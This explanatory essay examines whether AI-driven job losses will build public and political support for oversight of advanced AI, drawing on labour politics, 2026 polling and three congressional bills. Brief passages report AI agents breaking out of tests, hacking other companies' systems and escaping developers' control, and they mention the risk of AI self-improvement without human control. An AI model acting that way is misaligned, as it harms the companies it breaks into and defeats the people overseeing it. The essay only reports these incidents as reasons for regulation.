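Someone who blames AI for losing work may still have no interest in AI oversight, meaning the rules and institutions that governments or outside bodies use to test, monitor or restrict advanced AI. A programmer who cannot find a first job might instead want an income, a training place or a ban on software that rejects applicants. Job losses will build support for oversight only if people with such demands come to want oversight too, or if workers ally with people who want it for other reasons.

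### Five possible demands

The table lists five things a worried worker might ask for and what each would do for a junior worker whom a firm never hired because its senior staff use AI.

| Demand | Example | Effect for the junior |
|---|---|---|
| Job protection | Employers need workers' consent to automate | Little, because there is no job to protect |
| Redistribution | A tax on AI companies pays people who lose work | Some income, if the junior counts as having lost work |
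| Retraining | Government pays for courses and work placements | A way into another trade |
| Limits on AI at work | Employers may not let AI decide whom to hire or dismiss | Fairer applications, but no extra post |
| Oversight of advanced AI | Government evaluators test new models before release | Little, because firms already have the tool |

A government could meet any of the first four demands without testing any AI models. Retraining is probably the least related to oversight, because someone retraining as a nurse has less reason to care how fast AI improves.

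Demand for job protection could lead to support for AI oversight if workers decide that slowing AI down is the only way to keep their jobs. Some AI safety advocates also want slower development, so that research on controlling AI can catch up, and both groups could then support the same law. Redistribution could lead to oversight through the records it requires. If payments depend on how many jobs AI has eliminated, an agency has to measure that, and AI companies hold much of the data. An agency that can demand records of how firms use a model is closer to being able to inspect the model itself.

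For his May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andrew Hall collected three years of state bills on AI. Most of the labour bills restrict how employers use AI to monitor workers or make automatic decisions about them. Democrats tend to sponsor these bills, while Republicans prefer bills that collect data on jobs and plan for the workforce. Neither kind would stop a firm from giving its programmers AI and hiring fewer of them, though a reporting rule could reveal this if it required firms to count the posts they left unfilled.

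### The case that job losses will build support

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, the commentator Anton Leicht argued in early 2025 that jobs could come to dominate AI policy. Voters notice job losses, because the news reports unemployment figures and most people might soon know someone who has lost work to AI. Job security also affects how they vote. Politicians have long campaigned on jobs, but they have hardly ever campaigned on the risk that an AI system escapes human control. At the White House launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, reporters kept asking about employment.

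Leicht saw three choices for safety advocates. They could ally with the workers and firms that AI threatens, as they did in California when they sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB-1047, an AI safety bill. Such an alliance would make it harder to present safety as compatible with new technology. They could ally with the technologists who expect AI to transform the economy, but they would share the blame if voters turned against AI. Or they could stay out of the argument and risk having no politician willing to take on a politically damaging fight for them.

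Some campaigners think job loss is the event most likely to mobilise the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, who expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy sees these issues as symptoms of a deeper problem, that a few investors and executives hold great power and answer to nobody, which also worries people who fear a catastrophe. A worker who wants a job back and accepts this view could come to want outsiders to inspect AI companies too.

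Senator Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned for workers for decades, is the clearest example of someone supporting both causes. In February 2026 he visited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In September he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But Sanders already distrusted large companies, so his example is weak evidence of how a displaced designer or programmer would react.

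Public protests have not yet combined concern about jobs with calls for AI oversight. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office to oppose the AI race. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. According to Transformer, the real protesters carried more esoteric signs, including one about pausing AI.

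### The case that they will lead somewhere else

In a later essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argued that politicians now wanted to act on job losses but had no workable policy. He judged proposals by whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce them as a bill the next day. He thought a universal basic income failed this test because most Americans opposed it in 2020, and because a government could stop paying people once it no longer needed their labour. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, but few voters would see how it would help them. Bans on using AI for certain tasks would delay job losses until competitors without such bans took the business.

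Leicht feared that politicians would fill the gap by adapting policies they already favoured. Allies of unions might copy the restrictions on automation in American ports, and supporters of tariffs might present tariffs as a way to create jobs that AI cannot do. Such measures would do little about job losses and nothing to make advanced AI safer. AI experts could also lose influence if politicians found their ideas unusable.

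Another idea is to keep people in charge of work that AI does. Leicht liked the aim but doubted that governments could steer companies away from building autonomous agents. Indirect displacement poses a further difficulty, because a person is already in charge. Suppose a state required a lawyer to supervise every contract that AI drafts. Clients could no longer rely on a chatbot alone, so lawyers as a group would keep more work. But senior lawyers could do the supervising, so the rule would turn some direct job losses into indirect ones and do little for the juniors who used to write the drafts.

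Hall defines a real backlash as demands for specific and punitive policies. His threshold for one is a rise of two percentage points in unemployment, which he admits is arbitrary. He bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so two points would have been enough to change the result in 2024.

AI could do considerable harm in some trades without reaching Hall's threshold. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, unemployment among cognitive workers is 1.6 percentage points higher under substantial change than under modest change. These workers make up 62 percent of all workers, so if nobody else were affected, overall unemployment would be only about one point higher. Under extreme change, it would be about nine points higher than under modest change.

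If a backlash comes, Hall expects people to demand bans on AI in particular sectors, workers' consent to automation, very high taxes on AI companies and perhaps their break-up. A ban on AI in hospitals, for example, would leave companies free to train more powerful models. Hall would rather have governments and AI companies prepare measures that take effect only when needed, such as a commitment to share profits once unemployment passes a set level. A trigger based on unemployment alone would miss graduates who settle for other work. Hall also suggests an automated auditing system to monitor AI companies and their effects on society, which would be a form of oversight.

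Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer think focusing on technology is a mistake. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they attribute slow wage growth to policies that weakened workers' position, such as those that caused unions to decline and the federal minimum wage to lose value. They conclude that the best AI policy for workers is to give them more bargaining power.

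The example of a hundred workers whose output rises by 25 percent supports part of this view. An employer with all the bargaining power keeps eighty of them on a five-day week. A strong union could insist that all hundred keep their jobs and pay and work four days a week, which produces the same amount. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay. But bargaining power is less useful to a freelancer whose clients have left, or to a graduate whom no firm has hired. Workers who agree with Bivens and Zipperer would campaign for stronger labour law, and might not see the testing of advanced models as their concern.

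### How indirect losses divide a trade

Indirect displacement helps some workers in a trade and hurts others, whereas hardly any telephone operators could gain when AT&T installed mechanical switches. If the British experiment with ChatGPT users is a guide, the workers who gain may support training for those who lose out, but not limits on the tool.

The losses are also spread thinly across firms. After a year, the average firm in the Copilot study would have had about 16 fewer technical workers out of 823. The remaining 807 share an employer and perhaps a union, and many of them may like the tool. The people who would have filled the other 16 jobs have never met and do not know that they would have been hired. Most are probably young, since hiring fell most among juniors. Leicht notes that earlier job losses left lasting political scars in places such as Appalachia and the Rust Belt. Members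 of Congress spoke for those places, but the graduates whom firms never hired are not concentrated in any one district.

Even so, the graduates' difficulties may affect how other people vote. Hall cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, which found that voters judge the economy more by what happens to people like themselves than by national statistics. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that recessions change far more votes than the number of people who lose their jobs could explain. A graduate who spends a year looking for a first job may worry their parents, their friends and an older cousin in the same trade. These people may vote against the government as a result, but they won't necessarily want it to test AI models.

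Established workers may also fear that they will be next. In the translators' example, much depends on when they act. The table assumes, as before, that without AI the hundred translators need at least $20 a page.

| Translators with AI | Without AI | Out of work | Share of those still working who lack AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 5 | 89% |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 67 | 0 | 33 | 0% |

If translators thought only of their present position, a professional body could get a large majority for restricting AI when five people had lost work. It could get no majority once 33 had lost work, because everyone still in the trade would be using AI. If a trade waits for clear evidence of harm, the people who would have voted for limits may already have left.

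People who look ahead might vote differently. The AI-assisted translators' extra income disappears once they have to compete with one another, and later models may not need a translator at all. A translator who expects this would want to keep the current tool and delay its successor, so limits on how fast AI companies can develop more powerful models would suit them better than restrictions on AI in the workplace. The translators who have already left would gain almost nothing from such limits, because existing tools displaced them. So if indirect displacement builds support for oversight, some of that support may come from the people who kept their jobs. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI-assisted workers think this way.

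### What unions have asked for

A union that represents both juniors and seniors could unite them by bargaining for both groups, for example by accepting AI in return for a minimum number of entry-level posts. Professional bodies that control licences could require firms to train a certain number of newcomers, much as hospitals train doctors. But established members pay most of the dues, and some would benefit from fewer new competitors.

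In September 2026 the presidents of two large American unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Teamsters, endorsed the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's office published their statements with other endorsements. The bill would tax large technology companies and put the money into an "AI Horizon Fund", which would pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net.

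Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union praised the bill for bringing workers "to the table" and preparing people at every stage of their careers. She also called innovation and safety "two sides of the same coin". Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters said the bill would protect workers and support them as their jobs changed. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said its measures were for people just starting out as well as those who lose a job in mid-career. Including people just starting out matters for indirect displacement, because a fund that paid only dismissed workers would miss most of the junior workers affected.

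These are demands for redistribution, retraining and a say in how employers use AI. Neither union leader asked for tests of advanced models, but they may not oppose such tests, since they were endorsing a bill on another subject. Their statements show that unions can respond to AI's effect on jobs, and propose a tax on the companies responsible, without taking up oversight.

### What voters told pollsters in 2026

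Most American voters expect AI to increase unemployment, and most want it significantly regulated. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters. Of these, 35 percent strongly agreed that AI would increase unemployment and 43 percent somewhat agreed. Fifty-seven percent wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34 percent wanted some regulation and 9 percent preferred very little. Pharmaceuticals was the only industry in the survey that more voters wanted significantly regulated.

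The results for the groups in the survey provide little evidence that people want regulation because they fear for jobs.

| Group | Want significant regulation | Expect AI to raise unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Voted in a 2024 primary | 71% | 79% |
| Voted in the 2024 general election | 59% | 78% |
| Did not vote in the general election | 50% | 78% |
| Democrats | 65% | 81% |
| Republicans | 54% | 74% |

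People who voted in the general election were nine points more likely than non-voters to want significant regulation, but the two groups were equally likely to expect higher unemployment. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want significant regulation and also more likely to expect higher unemployment. Within each group, the people who worry about jobs might still be the ones who want regulation, but group averages can't show whether they are.

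Voters who want "regulation" may also have in mind something other than oversight of advanced AI. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43 percent chose the companies that develop it, 28 percent the government and 26 percent an independent body. Since 91 percent wanted at least some regulation, at least about a third of voters must want regulation and still think companies should be primarily responsible for safety. Primary voters were more likely than other voters to choose an independent body and less likely to choose the companies.

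Americans seem to care much less about AI when pollsters don't mention it. Hall describes a Fox News poll from April 2026 that asked people to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to them. AI did not appear in the results, and only 1 percent of answers fell under "other", so at most 1 percent can have named it. Laid-off workers also rarely named AI when Gallup asked them why they had lost their jobs. A candidate's promise to regulate AI can therefore win agreement without winning many votes.

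Fear of AI itself may have grown since then. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". But in a 2025 poll by Seismic, this kind of risk came last among people's concerns about AI, according to Transformer. Both results can be true because people can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about their children's jobs. If most voters already see AI as dangerous, though, advocates of oversight have less need to win their support by talking about jobs.

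Campaign funding also suggests that support for AI oversight is growing. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million and looked likely to dominate the 2026 midterm elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund received no new donations in the quarter before October, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force.

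### What the bills in Congress cover

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on advanced AI that were under discussion in Congress in December 2026. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests models | Other main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
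| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The comparison does not mention jobs. Neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), in which Representative Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, one of the Act's three sponsors, argued that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Senator Adam Schiff gave similar reasons in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), before introducing the MONITOR Act. He mentioned disruption to the economy once, alongside national security and everyday life, but wrote mainly about developers losing control of AI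 agents.

An earlier, wider version of the FRONTIER Act did address jobs. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released that draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. A summary from Trahan's office has a workforce section that starts with grants for AI education in schools and for research at less wealthy universities. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A commission of House Democrats that had consulted unions, companies and academics rejected the draft. In its *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the commission said many of those organisations agreed that it was no basis for discussion.

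In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part of the draft on audits and safety reports into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's November revision added the risk that AI systems will improve themselves without human control, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. The sponsors thus put safety first and left the workforce section for later, and even that section began with education rather than with help for people who lose work.

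The SAFE AI Act could still delay direct displacement. If the government limited how fast AI's capabilities grow, AI would take longer to reach the point where it no longer needs a practitioner to direct it. Indirect displacement by existing tools would continue. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, but a graduate who misses out on a job because a coding tool works as intended would presumably have no claim. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

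The history of the three bills suggests that Congress can take up AI oversight even without job losses. In May, Hall saw no radical agenda on AI among politicians. By December, members of Congress had proposed giving the government power to block models, although researchers had found little trace of AI in the national unemployment figures. Between those months, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited these incidents and whistleblowers' accounts to argue for binding safety standards, and made no argument about jobs.

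Job losses might still help such a bill to pass. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu's office (2026) already combines federal AI standards and a system for reporting incidents with a title on protecting workers, which includes a research centre to study AI's effect on the workforce. Adding help for workers to the SAFE AI Act could attract unions that have no strong view on model testing. But Hall finds that Democrats and Republicans differ more over AI's economic effects than over regulation in general, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Adding a tax like the one in Kelly's bill might win the Teamsters' support but lose Maloy's.
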